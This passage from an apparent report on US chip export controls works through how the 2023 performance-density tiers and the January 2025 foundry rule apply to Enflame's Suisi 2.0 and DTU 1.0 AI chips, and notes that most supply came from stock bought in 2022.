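Suisi 2.0 scores 3,040, since a chip's highest score is the one that counts. This assumes 19 bits for TF32, because the rule uses the bit length of the numbers being multiplied. Using the 32 bits that each number occupies in memory would give 5,120, above the limit of 4,800.

The 2023 rule also uses performance density, which is the score divided by the die area in square millimetres. A data-centre chip with a score of 3,040 falls into the strict tier if its density is at least 5.92, and into a second tier with lighter controls if its density is between 1.6 and 5.92. The Suisi 2.0's die area is unknown, but a single die cannot exceed 858 square millimetres, so the chip's density is at least 3.5 and the rule covers it. It would be in the strict tier if the die were smaller than about 514 square millimetres, and in the second tier otherwise. The second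 tier is more likely, because a 12-nanometre chip with this performance probably needs a large die.

The foundry rule of January 2025 presumes that any logic chip made on a 16/14-nanometre or finer process, or with FinFETs, belongs in the strict tier. A 12-nanometre FinFET chip meets both descriptions. A Chinese designer cannot clear its own chip, but an approved packaging company, or a foundry that packages the chip outside China, can do so by confirming that the finished product has fewer than 30 billion transistors. DTU 1.0 has 14.1 billion. At the density of Nvidia's V100, even the largest possible die would hold about 22 billion, so Suisi 2.0 would probably pass. That would only remove the presumption, and the limits from 2023 would still apply.

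Both later rules came too late to stop most of the supply. Enflame told the exchange that the second-generation products it sold in 2023 came mainly from stock it had bought in 2022.
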